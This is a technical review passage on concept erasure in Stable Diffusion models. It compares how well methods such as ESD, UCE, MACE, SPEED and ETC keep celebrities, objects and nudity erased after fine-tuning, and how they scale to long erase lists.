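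With three objects, MACE was as stable as UCE. With Iron Man, MACE had the largest increase of the four, although its score after fine-tuning varied by almost 17 points between runs. UCE removed so little unsafe content that its small increase does not measure durability.

The researchers also suggest that UCE's erasure may last because it edits only the cross-attention layers. This can't be the whole reason, because they mostly ran ESD on the same layers, and the celebrities and objects it erased came back almost completely.

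Still, UCE's erasure of celebrities persisted even when the researchers fine-tuned the matrices UCE had edited, and LoRA fine-tuning produced no resurgence.

Results from Li and colleagues suggest that UCE's resistance to resurgence depends on the fine-tuning method. They erased a single concept, "gun", and then fine-tuned the model on four pictures of a dog using DreamBooth, Custom Diffusion or LoRA. DreamBooth raised the share of test prompts that produced a gun from 2% to 24% for ESD, but only from 8% to 10% for UCE. Custom Diffusion, which trains the key and value matrices in cross-attention, raised it by eight percentage points for ESD and six for UCE. UCE's increase under Custom Diffusion was three times its increase under LoRA. Most of these scores are multiples of two percentage points, which suggests about 50 prompts, so UCE's six-point increase may be only three images. Even so,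 the results are a reason not to assume that UCE's edit is irreversible when later training changes the same matrices.

The math also gives reason to doubt that the closed form itself makes an edit last. The extra preservation terms give UCE's least-squares problem a unique solution. Gradient descent on the same objective would reach the same matrix if run long enough, and fine-tuning would then affect both models in the same way. UCE's durability must therefore come from its objective or from how fully it minimizes that objective. ESD has a different objective and stops after a limited number of steps, so either difference could explain why its edits are less durable.

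As the list of names grows, UCE has to fit more targets with the same matrix. Its edit should eventually become less exact for each name, and resurgence could then grow. With 100 celebrities, the score before fine-tuning was still only 0.1%, so fitting that many names had not yet visibly weakened the erasure. The flat celebrity curve is consistent with UCE being hard to reverse, but it doesn't show that this would hold for thousands of names.

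### Why ESD and not SDD?

Neither explanation easily accounts for SDD. Like ESD, it trains cross-attention by gradient descent, so if the algorithms differ because some edits are trained and others are closed-form, SDD and ESD should behave alike.

The difference between SDD and ESD on celebrities may not be real. SDD's erasure left many of the 100 celebrities recognisable, and its final score of 96.5% was close to ESD's. The three-object test is a fairer comparison because SDD erased those objects completely. After fine-tuning, SDD's score rose to 35.5%, while ESD's reached 99.0%. SDD's score could have risen much further when the number of objects increased from three to five, but the researchers report no effect from the increase.

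Distance from the original model does not obviously explain this gap. SDD's milder target and averaged weights should both keep it closer to the original model than ESD, so it should show more resurgence. But the researchers may have used different learning rates or numbers of steps for the two algorithms, which could have left SDD farther away, and they do not report the distances.

The distance explanation's prediction for longer lists depends on the training schedule. A copy of an ESD training script on Hugging Face, *train-esd-class.py*, runs for 1,000 steps by default at a learning rate of 0.00001. The supplement to the ESD paper (Gandikota, 2023) gives the same two values for erasing artists. The script uses the Adam optimiser, which typically changes each weight by no more than about the learning rate per step. A weight can therefore move by roughly 0.01 in total, no matter how many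 names are on the list.

A weight moves that far only if every step pushes it the same way. If the pushes were random, it would typically end up about 0.0003 from its start, because random steps add up with the square root of their number ($\sqrt{1{,}000} \times 0.00001$). Names that pull a weight in different directions would leave it closer to its original value. Under this schedule, the distance explanation therefore predicts that resurgence grows with the list. If the developer instead adds more steps for every name, the weights may move further as the list grows, which would reverse the prediction.

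Lee and colleagues found that the distance stayed nearly constant under joint erasure as more names were erased together. If ESD behaves the same way, total distance cannot explain why its resurgence grows. The distance per name could still shrink, which leads to the third explanation.

### Less training for each name

Hugging Face's copy of the script can sample names at random from a list, so with the default total number of steps, each of 100 names gets about ten. That may be enough to stop the model from drawing a face but not enough to make the change last. Accuracy would then look good for every list before fine-tuning, and the weakness would appear only afterwards.

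This hypothesis is untested, and Suriyakumar and colleagues may not have used this schedule. But the hypothesis makes different predictions for different algorithms, and we can compare those predictions with the results they report.

Lu et al. designed MACE to train separately on each name, so the hypothesis predicts a flat curve for it. The curve is flat in the later version of the study but not in the first. UCE has no training steps, so the hypothesis predicts nothing about it.

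If the researchers sampled names at random when training SDD, each name would get fewer steps on longer lists, and SDD should have behaved like ESD. If they instead joined the names into one prompt, as in SDD's original method, every step would train all of them. This could explain the flat curve for objects, because a prompt with five objects easily fits into the text encoder.

Prompt truncation could also explain part of SDD's failure with celebrities. If SDD joined 100 celebrities' names into one prompt, the encoder would cut it off after roughly 25 names, and the model would never train on the rest. SDD's poor score before fine-tuning makes this explanation plausible.

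The hypothesis fits SalUn, Scissorhands and EraseDiff less well. They pool the images of all the concepts, so a fixed number of steps would also mean less training for each concept. Resurgence should then grow with the number of concepts erased, but the researchers report no such growth. For SalUn, poor erasure before fine-tuning may hide the effect.

The strongest evidence against the hypothesis comes from ESD. If training took 1,000 steps in total, each object in the three-object test would get about 333 steps, while each of 100 celebrities would get ten. Yet the objects came back at least as completely as the celebrities. Objects may be harder to erase by changing cross-attention, but the result suggests that hundreds of steps per concept don't guarantee lasting erasure. Less training may make resurgence worse without being the main cause.

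### An experiment to separate the explanations

In a new experiment, researchers could use ESD on the cross-attention layers and follow the five celebrities who appear on the lists of 5, 10 and 100 names. They would also erase each of the five alone, so that the results for 1, 5, 10 and 100 names covered the same people. They would compare three versions of the edit.

In the first, every run gets 1,000 steps, however long the list is. In the second, every name gets 100 steps, so the total rises from 100 for one name to 10,000 for 100 names. (The two versions are identical for ten names, which provides a useful check.) The third takes the weights from the second and shrinks the edit until it is as long as the first version's edit for the same list. If $W_0$ is the original matrix and $W_2$ the result of the second version, the third uses

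$$W_3 = W_0 + r\,(W_2 - W_0),$$

where $r$ makes the distances match. If the second version happened to move the weights less than the first, $r$ would be above 1 and would lengthen the edit instead.

| If resurgence depends on | 1,000 steps in total | 100 steps per name | 100 steps per name, distance matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training per name | Grows with the list | Stays flat | Stays flat |
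| Distance from the original weights | Grows only if the distance shrinks | Falls if the distance grows | Same as with 1,000 steps in total |
| The number of names itself | Grows | Grows | Grows |

Shrinking an edit may also weaken the erasure, so the researchers would need to compare recovered shares and exclude any run that had not removed the celebrities before fine-tuning. They should also test each model after several amounts of fine-tuning, perhaps 20, 100 and 1,000 steps, because ESD may be so close to complete recovery at 1,000 steps that the three versions look the same.

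The cost would be modest. With three random seeds, the erasures would take about 60,000 training steps and the fine-tuning another 72,000.

A smaller experiment could test the explanation based on UCE's closed form. Researchers would train the cross-attention matrices on UCE's own objective, picking names at random for 1,000 steps, and compare the result with the exact solution. If erased concepts came back much more in the trained version, and the gap grew with longer lists, the cause would be stopping training too early. If the concepts stayed erased in both versions, UCE's advantage over ESD would probably come from redirecting each name to a mapping concept while holding the retained names in place. Running SDD once with joined names and once with random sampling, on lists short enough to fit in a prompt, would show whether joining the names explains its difference from ESD.

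## Fine-tuning studies by other research groups

Several groups outside MIT have fine-tuned erased models on ordinary images and also found that erased concepts come back. None of these studies varies the number of erased concepts, $N$, so they do not test whether resurgence grows with $N$. In their main experiments, they erase either one concept or one broad category, such as sexual content, from each model. They show how severe resurgence can be when $N = 1$, and some propose remedies.

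### Ten concepts, erased one at a time

George and colleagues tested nine erasure algorithms and ten target concepts on Stable Diffusion v1.4, erasing a single concept from each model. For each target, GPT-4o listed ten related concepts, and the researchers fine-tuned the erased model on these in turn, starting with the closest. For "golf ball", they began with golf clubs and tees and ended with yoga mats and piano keyboards. They used 50 generated images per concept and trained the model on each image eight times. A classifier screened out any images that showed the erased concept.

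The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept before and after fine-tuning on all ten related concepts. It covers eight of the targets and the three most relevant algorithms.

| Erased concept | Unedited model | ESD | MACE | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | 98% | 0% → 54% | 0% → 15% | 1% → 11% |
| Dog | 100% | 18% → 100% | 28% → 49% | 0% → 5% |
| Pikachu | 100% | 0% → 39% | 3% → 24% | 0% → 2% |
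| Brad Pitt | 68% | 3% → 54% | 4% → 33% | 4% → 24% |
| Angelina Jolie | 92% | 8% → 52% | 28% → 32% | 34% → 36% |
| Lionel Messi | 71% | 8% → 55% | 28% → 38% | 24% → 36% |
| Van Gogh's style | 98% | 8% → 44% | not tested | 31% → 53% |
| Nudity | 95% | 24% → 73% | 16% → 70% | not tested |

ESD gained the most for every target except nudity, and MACE usually gained more than UCE. Suriyakumar and colleagues found the same order for celebrities.

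ESD's erasure can fail even when it targets only one concept. ESD had erased only dogs, and this much fine-tuning brought them back completely, so erasing more concepts could not have made the result for dogs any worse.

George and colleagues count a concept as revived only if classifier accuracy reaches 30% and the CLIP score comes within 0.02 of the unedited model's. The second condition excludes some large recoveries. The nudity score rose from 16% to 70% for MACE and from 0% to 61% for another algorithm, Receler, but neither counts as a revival because the CLIP scores stayed too low.

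The researchers also report scores after fine-tuning on four and seven concepts, and find that scores rise gradually with the number of concepts. This is the number of concepts in the fine-tuning data, so the trend doesn't show the effect of erasing more concepts. The rise may not even be due to the greater variety of concepts, because each extra concept also added 400 image presentations.

George and colleagues write in their abstract that erased concepts revive even when the fine-tuning prompts are general or unrelated. The golf ball result for ESD is weak evidence for this, because the concept had already revived after four rounds of fine-tuning on golf clubs, golf tees, driving ranges and miniature golf.

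### Similar tests, different scores

*Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Aladawi, Alam and Karray, 2026) repeated this test for golf balls and Van Gogh's style, again erasing one concept per model. Both concepts also revived after erasure with ESD-u, the version of ESD that leaves cross-attention alone. The golf ball returned after fine-tuning on only 50 images. With ESD-x, which edits only cross-attention, the golf ball returned later and Van Gogh's style did not revive at all. This agrees with the MIT finding that ESD's erasure lasts longer when it changes cross-attention.

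The two teams got very different results with UCE. George and colleagues' UCE model generated golf balls in 1% of images before fine-tuning, whereas Aladawi and colleagues' model generated them in 80%. Aladawi and colleagues suspect that UCE is sensitive to its settings and to the format of the text embeddings.

UCE's celebrity results also vary between studies. In George and colleagues' test, accuracy for Brad Pitt rose by 20 points after UCE had erased only him. In the MIT study, UCE's scores stayed below 1% even with 100 celebrities erased. George and colleagues may have used more fine-tuning, and their classifier may sometimes mistake a stranger for the celebrity. Comparing these two results would not show the effect of $N$, because differences between set-ups could easily be larger than that effect.

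### Fine-tuning on four pictures of a dog

Li and colleagues erased "gun", nudity and Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion v1.5, one concept per model, and fine-tuned each model on the dog pictures for 200 steps. The table shows the share of ordinary test prompts that produced a gun in the gun-erased models, for all seven methods. ResAlign and SHACE are designed to make erasure survive fine-tuning, and FMN, SPM and Co-Erasing are other erasure algorithms.

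| Method | Before fine-tuning | After DreamBooth | After LoRA | After Custom Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% | 24% | 6% | 10% |
| UCE | 8% | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| FMN | 26% | 30% | 32% | 28% |
| SPM | 22% | 24% | 26% | 30% |
| Co-Erasing | 0% | 14% | 14% | 10% |
| ResAlign | 4% | 8% | 4% | 8% |
| SHACE | 0% | 6% | 2% | 2% |

With about 50 test prompts, ESD's increase under DreamBooth is about 11 images, and SHACE's advantage over ResAlign is one to three images.

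UCE did much worse with nudity. Its score rose from 28% to 54% after DreamBooth and to 58% after Custom Diffusion, even though nudity was the only concept erased. The detector counts bare feet, armpits and bellies as well as more explicit nudity, so some of these images may be fairly mild. Still, the score roughly doubled after fine-tuning, as measured by the same detector.

### Do some attention heads drift back?

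Li and colleagues explain recovery through attention heads. A cross-attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, each with its own slice of the query, key and value matrices. The researchers first fine-tuned the unedited model on five everyday subjects, including a backpack and a toy car, to see which heads changed least.

For each head, they found the eight directions in which its outputs varied most. If the columns of $U_0$ are these directions before fine-tuning and the columns of $U_s$ are the directions after $s$ steps, their similarity is

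$$\text{Sim} = \frac{\lVert U_0^T U_s \rVert_F^2}{8},$$

where the numerator is the sum of the squared entries of $U_0^T U_s$. The result is 1 if the two sets of directions span the same space and 0 if they are perpendicular. The researchers combined this with a measure of how much the size of the output changed, and called the 30 steadiest heads "stable".

They then fine-tuned several erased models and compared each head's output with that of the original model. The outputs of the stable heads were closer to the original than those of 30 random heads or the 30 least stable ones. Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning tends to move stable heads back toward their original behaviour, which would undo any part of the erasure stored in them.

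However, the comparison includes distances only after fine-tuning. A head close to the original may have drifted back, or the erasure may have barely changed it. Measuring the same distances before fine-tuning would distinguish these cases.

SHACE (Stable-Head-Aware Concept Erasure) trains towards a target like ESD's but freezes the weights of the stable heads, so the erasure has to change other weights. After the same training without freezing, the model produced guns for 0% of prompts before DreamBooth and 34% afterwards. Freezing the 30 stable heads reduced the rate after DreamBooth to 6%.

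But freezing 30 random heads or the 30 *least* stable heads also reduced it to 4%. Choosing stable heads helped only on prompts optimised to bring the gun back. So for ordinary prompts, freezing heads seems to help regardless of which ones are frozen. This is evidence against the drift explanation, at least as the main reason SHACE works.

SHACE held up well in the other tests with guns. Its score was still only 8% after 600 DreamBooth steps, and 4% after fine-tuning with either of two methods that the researchers had not used to choose the heads. Freezing the stable heads during ordinary ESD training also lowered ESD's score after DreamBooth, from 24% to 10%.

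SHACE does not guarantee that a concept stays erased if the model is later trained on that concept itself. Such training can often restore a concept quickly, as Liu and Zhang (2025) showed for UCE and ESD in *Erased or Dormant?*.

### Simulating fine-tuning during erasure

ResAlign, from a different team, takes later fine-tuning into account while erasing. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, minimise

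$$L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) + \alpha R(\theta) + \beta\bigl[L_{\text{harm}}(\theta_{\text{FT}}) - L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\bigr].$$

$L_{\text{harm}}$ is low when the model is bad at denoising sexual images, and $R$ penalises changes to its other predictions. $\theta_{\text{FT}}$ stands for the weights after simulated fine-tuning, so the bracket measures how much harmful ability the fine-tuning restores.

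To reduce the bracket, the program needs to know how changing $\theta$ would change $\theta_{\text{FT}}$. Tracking this through every fine-tuning step would take too much memory. ResAlign instead treats the fine-tuned weights as the solution to

$$\min_{\theta'}\; L_{\text{FT}}(\theta') + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \theta' - \theta \rVert^2,$$

where $L_{\text{FT}}$ is the fine-tuning loss. The second term keeps the solution near the starting point, as a short fine-tuning run would.

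Suppose the model has only one weight, and $L_{\text{FT}}$ has curvature $h$. Setting the derivative to zero shows that moving the starting weight by 1 moves the fine-tuned weight by $1/(1+h)$, which is about 0.67 for $h = 0.5$. In a real model, $h$ is a very large matrix, so ResAlign approximates the answer by starting at $x = 0$ and repeatedly replacing $x$ with $1 - hx$. In this example, five rounds give 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.6875.

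ResAlign also varies the simulated fine-tuning. It samples different images, learning rates and optimisers, runs between 5 and 30 steps, and trains either all the weights or a LoRA module.

The main experiments erase one category, sexual content, from Stable Diffusion v1.4. The table shows how often test prompts produced such content before and after 200 steps of full fine-tuning on two benign image collections. The unedited model produced it for 36.0% of the prompts.

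| Method | Before fine-tuning | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.1% |
| SafeGen | 12.0% | 31.5% | 33.4% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8% | 10.4% | 29.8% |
| LCFDSD-NG | 7.9% | 22.4% | 24.7% |
| LCFDSD-LT | 18.3% | 24.7% | 28.3% |
| ResAlign | 0.1% | 1.9% | 6.9% |

On DiffusionDB, the recovered share was 82% for AdvUnlearn, 52% for ESD and 19% for ResAlign. AdvUnlearn had the lowest rate of the five older methods before fine-tuning, so a low initial rate did not reliably predict lasting erasure.

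Most of ResAlign's improvement came from varying the simulated data. On DreamBench++, the rate after fine-tuning was 22.7% without simulation and 18.3% with simulation on fixed data and settings. Varying the data lowered it to 3.2%, and varying the settings as well lowered it to 1.9%.

The SHACE study tested ResAlign independently. ResAlign's nudity score was 12% before fine-tuning and no more than 14% after any of the three main fine-tuning methods. Its score for guns was less stable, rising from 4% to 14% after fine-tuning with a method called BOFT.

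### Two other remedies

In *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024), Kim, Choi and colleagues, some of whom helped develop SDD, erased nudity from a model with ESD and then fine-tuned it on Pokémon pictures. When they used LoRA for both steps, the share of images with nudity rose from 0.7% to 5.8%. It rose quickly at first, before the model had fully learned the Pokémon style. The researchers took this as a sign that the weights initially move back towards those of the original model.

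They also subtracted the fine-tuning module from the original model's weights, and this suppressed nudity to some extent. The module therefore seems to have learned the opposite of the erasure as well as the new style. They propose Modular LoRA, which stores the erasure in a separate module, detaches it during fine-tuning and reattaches it afterwards. This method suits a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, but a user who has the weights could leave the erasure module off.

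Aladawi and colleagues instead give an already erased model 100 extra training steps. They first record each layer's inputs for prompts about things that look like the erased concept, such as pearls and eggs for a golf ball. They then find the main directions of these inputs and build a matrix $P$ that projects onto them. Each extra step replaces the gradient $\nabla$ with

$$\nabla - \nabla P,$$

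which leaves the layer's response to inputs in those directions unchanged.

The equations don't support the researchers' claim that this guarantees later fine-tuning cannot undo the erasure. The projection applies only during the 100 extra steps, and users who fine-tune the model later will use ordinary gradients. For ESD-u, the treatment lowered the peak score for Van Gogh's style from 71% to 29%, just below the 30% threshold for revival. The golf ball still revived, but after four fine-tuning concepts instead of one. For ESD-x, the treatment did not delay the golf ball's return.

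### Would these remedies work for long lists?

None of these studies tests a remedy on a long erase set, where the remedies would probably face different problems. ResAlign needs example images of whatever it erases, so a list of 100 celebrities would require images of all 100. It would also have to keep its simulated fine-tuning from restoring any of them.

If SHACE erased more concepts, they would have to share the weights that remain trainable. Freezing 50 heads instead of 30 already weakened the erasure of a single concept. Before fine-tuning, 6% of prompts produced a gun with 50 heads frozen, compared with none with 30. Aladawi and colleagues' method would need lookalikes for every erased concept, and protecting more directions leaves fewer for the extra training to use. In their test with Van Gogh's style, protecting too many directions made the style return.

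Modular LoRA may be the easiest to extend to more concepts, because detaching the module protects the whole erasure from fine-tuning, no matter how many concepts it covers. The module would still have to erase all of them well and keep working when combined with the user's changes.

### Looking for what remains without fine-tuning

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, examined erased models without changing their weights. They used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that represent a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. They tested six erasure algorithms and 13 concepts, with one concept erased at a time.

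To audit a model that had lost "cat", the researchers compared its activity on pairs of prompts that differed only in the words "cat" and "dog". They did the same with the original model and picked out features that distinguished the two animals less strongly after erasure. From the original model's values for these features, they built a vector $v$. While the erased model generated an image, they changed its internal activity $h$ to

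$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The table shows how often this brought the concept back.

| Erased concept | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 74% | 10% | 76% | 62% |
| Bicycle | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fire hydrant | 69% | 18% | 92% | 56% |
| Van Gogh's style | 12% | 0% | 15% | not audited |
| Pikachu | 9% | 3% | 0% | 6% |
| Nudity | 71% | 48% | 59% | 77% |

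Vectors built from random features brought these concepts back in at most 6% of images, so the effect depends on choosing the right features. The main scores somewhat overstate the effect, because the researchers tried two ways of choosing where to add the vector and reported the better result for each case. Some images counted as successes contained only textures or parts of the concept.

Because $v$ comes from the original model, it may supply the missing information itself, so a high score does not prove that the erased model still contains the concept. To score highly, though, the erased model must at least be able to turn that information into a picture. UCE's perfect score for bicycles suggests that its edit left this ability largely intact.

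In the audit, adding a vector generally restored concepts more easily after erasure with ESD-x than with ESD-u, but ESD-x resisted fine-tuning better. How easily a vector restores a concept is therefore a poor substitute for measuring resurgence directly.

An audit like this could still help with UCE, whose celebrity scores are too close to zero to show whether longer lists leave stronger traces. Researchers could use UCE to erase 5, 10 and 100 celebrities from separate copies of a model, then add the same vector for Adam Driver, who is on all three lists, to each copy. If his likeness returned more easily in the copy with the longest list, the shared vector could not explain the difference.

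## Experiments that erase a hundred or more concepts without later fine-tuning

An erased celebrity may not reappear after fine-tuning because the erasure lasted, or because the model can no longer draw celebrities at all. Such general damage becomes more likely as more concepts are erased. When Li et al. erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion v1.4 with UCE, the Giphy detector recognised none of them, but it also recognised only 21% of the celebrities the model was supposed to keep, down from 90%. Newer methods do much less damage. However, the main experiments that erase this many concepts don't fine-tune the model afterwards, so they only show its state at the point where a resurgence test would begin.

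### A hundred celebrities in one operation

When Lu et al. introduced MACE and the 100-celebrity test in 2024, they described earlier methods as typically limited to erasing fewer than five concepts at a time. In their comparison, UCE erased celebrities effectively, but its accuracy on retained celebrities fell quickly once more than ten names were erased. Its image quality on everyday captions also broke down, at least when it had only 100 retained names to protect.

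Li et al. later ran the test with 10, 50 and 100 names, adding their own method, SPEED, and two others. ConAbl trains the model to treat a name like a more generic prompt, and RECE repeats a UCE-style edit on embeddings that still bring the concept back. The last column shows FID on everyday captions after 100 erasures. The other cells show accuracy on erased celebrities, then on retained ones.

| Method | 10 names | 50 names | 100 names | FID |
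|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 92.0% / 89.7% | 93.1% / 89.7% | 90.2% / 89.7% | – |
| ConAbl | 60.8% / 77.9% | 64.0% / 75.4% | 42.9% / 58.8% | 235 |
| UCE | 0.2% / 71.2% | 0.0% / 31.9% | 0.0% / 20.9% | 185 |
| RECE | 0.3% / 67.4% | 1.0% / 19.8% | 2.4% / 23.7% | 178 |
| MACE | 1.6% / 87.7% | 3.4% / 84.3% | 4.8% / 80.2% | 50 |
| SPEED | 1.8% / 89.1% | 3.5% / 88.5% | 5.9% / 85.5% | 45 |

UCE's accuracy on erased celebrities is practically zero for every list. The damage, and how it varies with the length of the list, therefore can't be seen from that score alone.

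Seo and colleagues also tested ESD on 50 celebrities from the same benchmark. ESD-x reduced the detector's recognition rate from about 91% to 7.3% for the erased celebrities and 10.4% for the retained ones, so it removed the retained celebrities almost as completely as the erased ones. ESD-u was only slightly more selective, at 21.2% and 28.2% respectively. In the same test, UCE kept 1.4% of the retained celebrities, compared with 31.9% in Li et al.'s test with 50 names. The damage from UCE evidently depends heavily on its settings.

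The damage from ESD-x barely showed in images generated from everyday captions, where its FID was 14.4, compared with 14.0 for the unedited model. Lu et al. found the same pattern when they erased 100 artists. ESD-x lowered the CLIP score from 29.6 to 20.9 for erased artists and from 28.9 to 21.2 for retained ones, but FID rose only from 14.0 to 15.2.

This makes the ESD result in the MIT study harder to interpret, where fine-tuning brought the 100 erased celebrities back almost completely. If that model had also lost most of the retained celebrities, training on portraits may have restored its ability to draw famous people in general. A provider would still have a model that draws the erased celebrities, but the cause would be the repair of widespread damage rather than anything specific to those names.

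An experiment with MACE shows that a method can lower accuracy on erased concepts at the expense of retained ones. Lu et al. trained only the value matrices in its LoRA modules and varied the number of steps. With one step per name, accuracy was 15.4% on erased celebrities and 82.4% on retained ones. With 50 steps, these figures fell to 0.8% and 38.7%. Training the key and value matrices together for 50 steps worked much better, at 4.3% and 84.6%, even though accuracy on erased celebrities was higher than with 50 steps on the value matrices alone.

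### SPEED protects the retained names exactly

UCE looks for a compromise between erased and retained names. SPEED only allows edits that leave the outputs for retained names unchanged. Let the columns of $C_0$ be the embeddings of the retained names. The directions perpendicular to all of them form what is called a null space, and $P$ is the matrix that projects onto it. Li et al. use the edit $\Delta P$ and choose $\Delta$ to minimise

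$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert (W + \Delta P)c_i - W c_i^* \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P \rVert^2.$$

Since $PC_0 = 0$, no choice of $\Delta$ can change a retained name's output. The last term keeps the edit small.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, Celebrity A was at $(1,0)$, Celebrity B at $(1,1)$ and the retained celebrity at $(0,1)$, and both erased names had the target $(0.5, 0.5)$. UCE missed all three targets by one third. Here, $P$ keeps only the first coordinate of an embedding, which is 1 for both A and B, so the edit has to shift them by the same amount. Ignoring the size penalty, the best shift is $(-0.5, 0)$, which sends A to $(0.5, 0)$ and B to $(0.5, 1)$. The retained celebrity's embedding does not change, but both erased names miss their target by one half.

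Under the constraint, the conflict affects only the erased names. The celebrity results are consistent with this, as SPEED's accuracy on erased names rises from 1.8% to 5.9% as the list grows. Fine-tuning might also undo a less exact redirection more easily, in which case SPEED would show more resurgence on longer lists, but nobody seems to have tested this.

SPEED also runs out of free dimensions if it has to protect too many concepts. Embeddings in Stable Diffusion v1.4 have 768 dimensions, so 100 independent retained names leave 668 free. With 700 retained names, only 68 would be left for erasing 100 celebrities. A method with too few free dimensions has to treat directions that the retained names use slightly as if they were free, which damages the retained names again.

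To avoid this, Li et al. first compute the erasure without any protection and measure how far each retained concept moves. They drop those that move less than average and add slightly altered copies of the rest. They also fix the outputs for the empty prompt and for the marker that starts every prompt, because both affect every image. In a test that erased only Van Gogh's style, these changes lowered the average FID for four other artists from 50 to 29.

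### Two thousand concepts

Seo and colleagues erased their 2,072 concepts with a method called ETC. It leaves the mapping from name to picture largely in place and adds a small network that alters the text embeddings before the image model uses them. If $M$ is the change this network makes, $f_t$ an embedding to erase, $f_m$ its replacement and $f_a$ an embedding to preserve, training minimises

$$\lVert W(f_t + M(f_t)) - W f_m \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W(f_a + M(f_a)) - W f_a \rVert^2.$$

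The network is a mixture of 16 "experts", which are smaller networks, and a router chooses among them for each embedding. Unlike UCE's matrix, the network is nonlinear, so how it changes the embedding of $a+p$ is not determined by how it changes $a$ and $p$ separately.

ETC doesn't need a list of retained concepts either. It puts each name into thousands of sentences and models the distribution of the resulting embeddings. It then erases points from the dense part of the distribution and preserves points from its fringe, along with random noise. This should confine each edit to a small region around the name.

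They also map each celebrity's name to its own replacement, a blend of three other celebrities that looks like none of them, instead of mapping every name to "a person". In the test with 50 names, this raised accuracy on retained celebrities from 86.5% to 89.4% and hardly changed accuracy on the erased ones.

No detector covers all 2,072 concepts, so 203 people each looked at 40 images and judged whether the concept was still present. The table shows how often they said yes, first for erased concepts, then for retained ones. CPE, an earlier method from some of the same researchers, also uses nonlinear modules.

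| Method | 949 celebrities erased | 693 styles erased | 430 characters erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 20.0% / 27.8% | 25.4% / 24.0% | 20.7% / 14.0% |
| SPEED | 21.6% / 21.7% | 14.3% / 19.4% | 9.8% / 12.7% |
| MACE | 39.6% / 46.8% | 31.0% / 31.7% | 16.2% / 16.2% |
| CPE | 16.4% / 54.4% | 22.4% / 60.0% | 11.5% / 43.0% |
| ETC | 9.9% / 68.8% | 13.0% / 71.9% | 13.0% / 71.9% |

(The identical figures for ETC on styles and characters may be a coincidence or a copying error.)

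SPEED and MACE, which both worked well on 100 celebrities, lost nearly all their selectivity. After SPEED, people recognised an erased celebrity as often as a retained one. If these models were tested for resurgence, a low score would be very weak evidence that the erasure had lasted.

ETC remained selective, but its own rates imply that about 240 of the 2,072 concepts were still recognisable before any fine-tuning. These concepts can't be identified from the ratings, because there were only 8,120 ratings for a pool of 20,143 images and most images were never rated. To count which concepts return, a study would need an automatic classifier or far more raters.

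The researchers also erased 515 concepts from the newer Stable Diffusion v3.5. People recognised 23% of the erased celebrities and 73% of the retained ones after ETC, and 42.5% of both groups after SPEED.

ETC might resist ordinary fine-tuning well. If users train the image model and leave the added network alone, the network still replaces an erased name before it reaches the weights they are training. The model could still draw the person, but not when given the name. To stop people from simply removing the network, Seo and colleagues add noise to the image model's weights and train the network to compensate, so that without it the model recognisably draws only 7% of the retained celebrities. This defends against deliberate tampering, and benign fine-tuning would need a separate test.

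### A separate edit for every prompt

HyperErase, which Sun and colleagues published in September 2026, separates edits further. It uses a second network, a hypernetwork, to generate a separate LoRA module for each prompt, so the modules for two celebrities never have to share one set of image-model weights. The largest test covers only 14 concepts, so it does not show that the approach works for hundreds.

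The concepts still share the hypernetwork, which caused a problem in an earlier design that stored the size of each weight change as a logarithm. The network can learn this value almost exactly for one concept, but it makes errors when there are several. Even if these errors average zero, converting back from logarithms makes the weight changes too large on average. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, the average size is multiplied by $e^{s^2/2}$, a 13% increase for $s = 0.5$. A LoRA module multiplies two matrices, so its total increase would be 28%.

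Sun and colleagues store square roots instead and take each concept's typical scale from the training examples. With these two changes and a related correction, the hypernetwork trained on all 14 concepts together produced 359 detections of exposed body parts, compared with 464 without the corrections and 357 when ESD erased only nudity.

### A hundred erasures in a row

Wu and colleagues erased 100 celebrities one after another and compared eight methods, including their own, CEASE, which they published in October 2026. They used a vision-language model, rather than the Giphy detector, to identify the person in each image. Even with unedited diffusion models, the vision-language model recognised only about 71–76% of the retained celebrities.

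| Method | v1.4: erased / retained | v1.5: erased / retained | v2.1: erased / retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 88.0% / 70.6% | 88.8% / 70.6% | 88.8% / 75.6% |
| ESD | 23.0% / 12.9% | 79.2% / 58.2% | 62.0% / 41.8% |
| UCE | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 47.0% / 68.2% |
| ConAbl | 0.0% / 0.0% | 2.0% / 1.8% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| RECE | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| CUIG-GradProj | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
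| Sculpting Memory | 1.0% / 0.3% | 0.6% / 0.6% | 0.0% / 0.4% |
| SPEED | 0.3% / 54.4% | 0.6% / 53.2% | 12.2% / 72.0% |
| CEASE | 3.5% / 65.9% | 4.0% / 65.4% | 34.2% / 69.6% |

On v1.4, UCE scored perfectly on erasure, but the resulting model could not generate a recognisable image of any retained celebrity. ESD left more of the erased celebrities recognisable than of the retained ones. CEASE kept 93% of the original accuracy on retained celebrities, and SPEED kept 77%.

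These results don't always hold on other models. Stable Diffusion versions 1.4 and 1.5 have the same kind of text encoder, yet ESD left 23% of the erased celebrities recognisable in one and 79% in the other. On version 2.1, CEASE left a third of the erased celebrities recognisable. SPEED had better accuracy than CEASE on both groups, but CEASE changed everyday images less.

The failures of CUIG-GradProj and Sculpting Memory are more surprising than UCE's because both methods were designed to handle erasure requests that arrive one after another. CUIG-GradProj, from Lee and colleagues' work on continual unlearning, removes the part of each erasure's gradient that would affect related concepts. Sculpting Memory limits which weights each step can change and trains the new model to match the previous step's model on other concepts.

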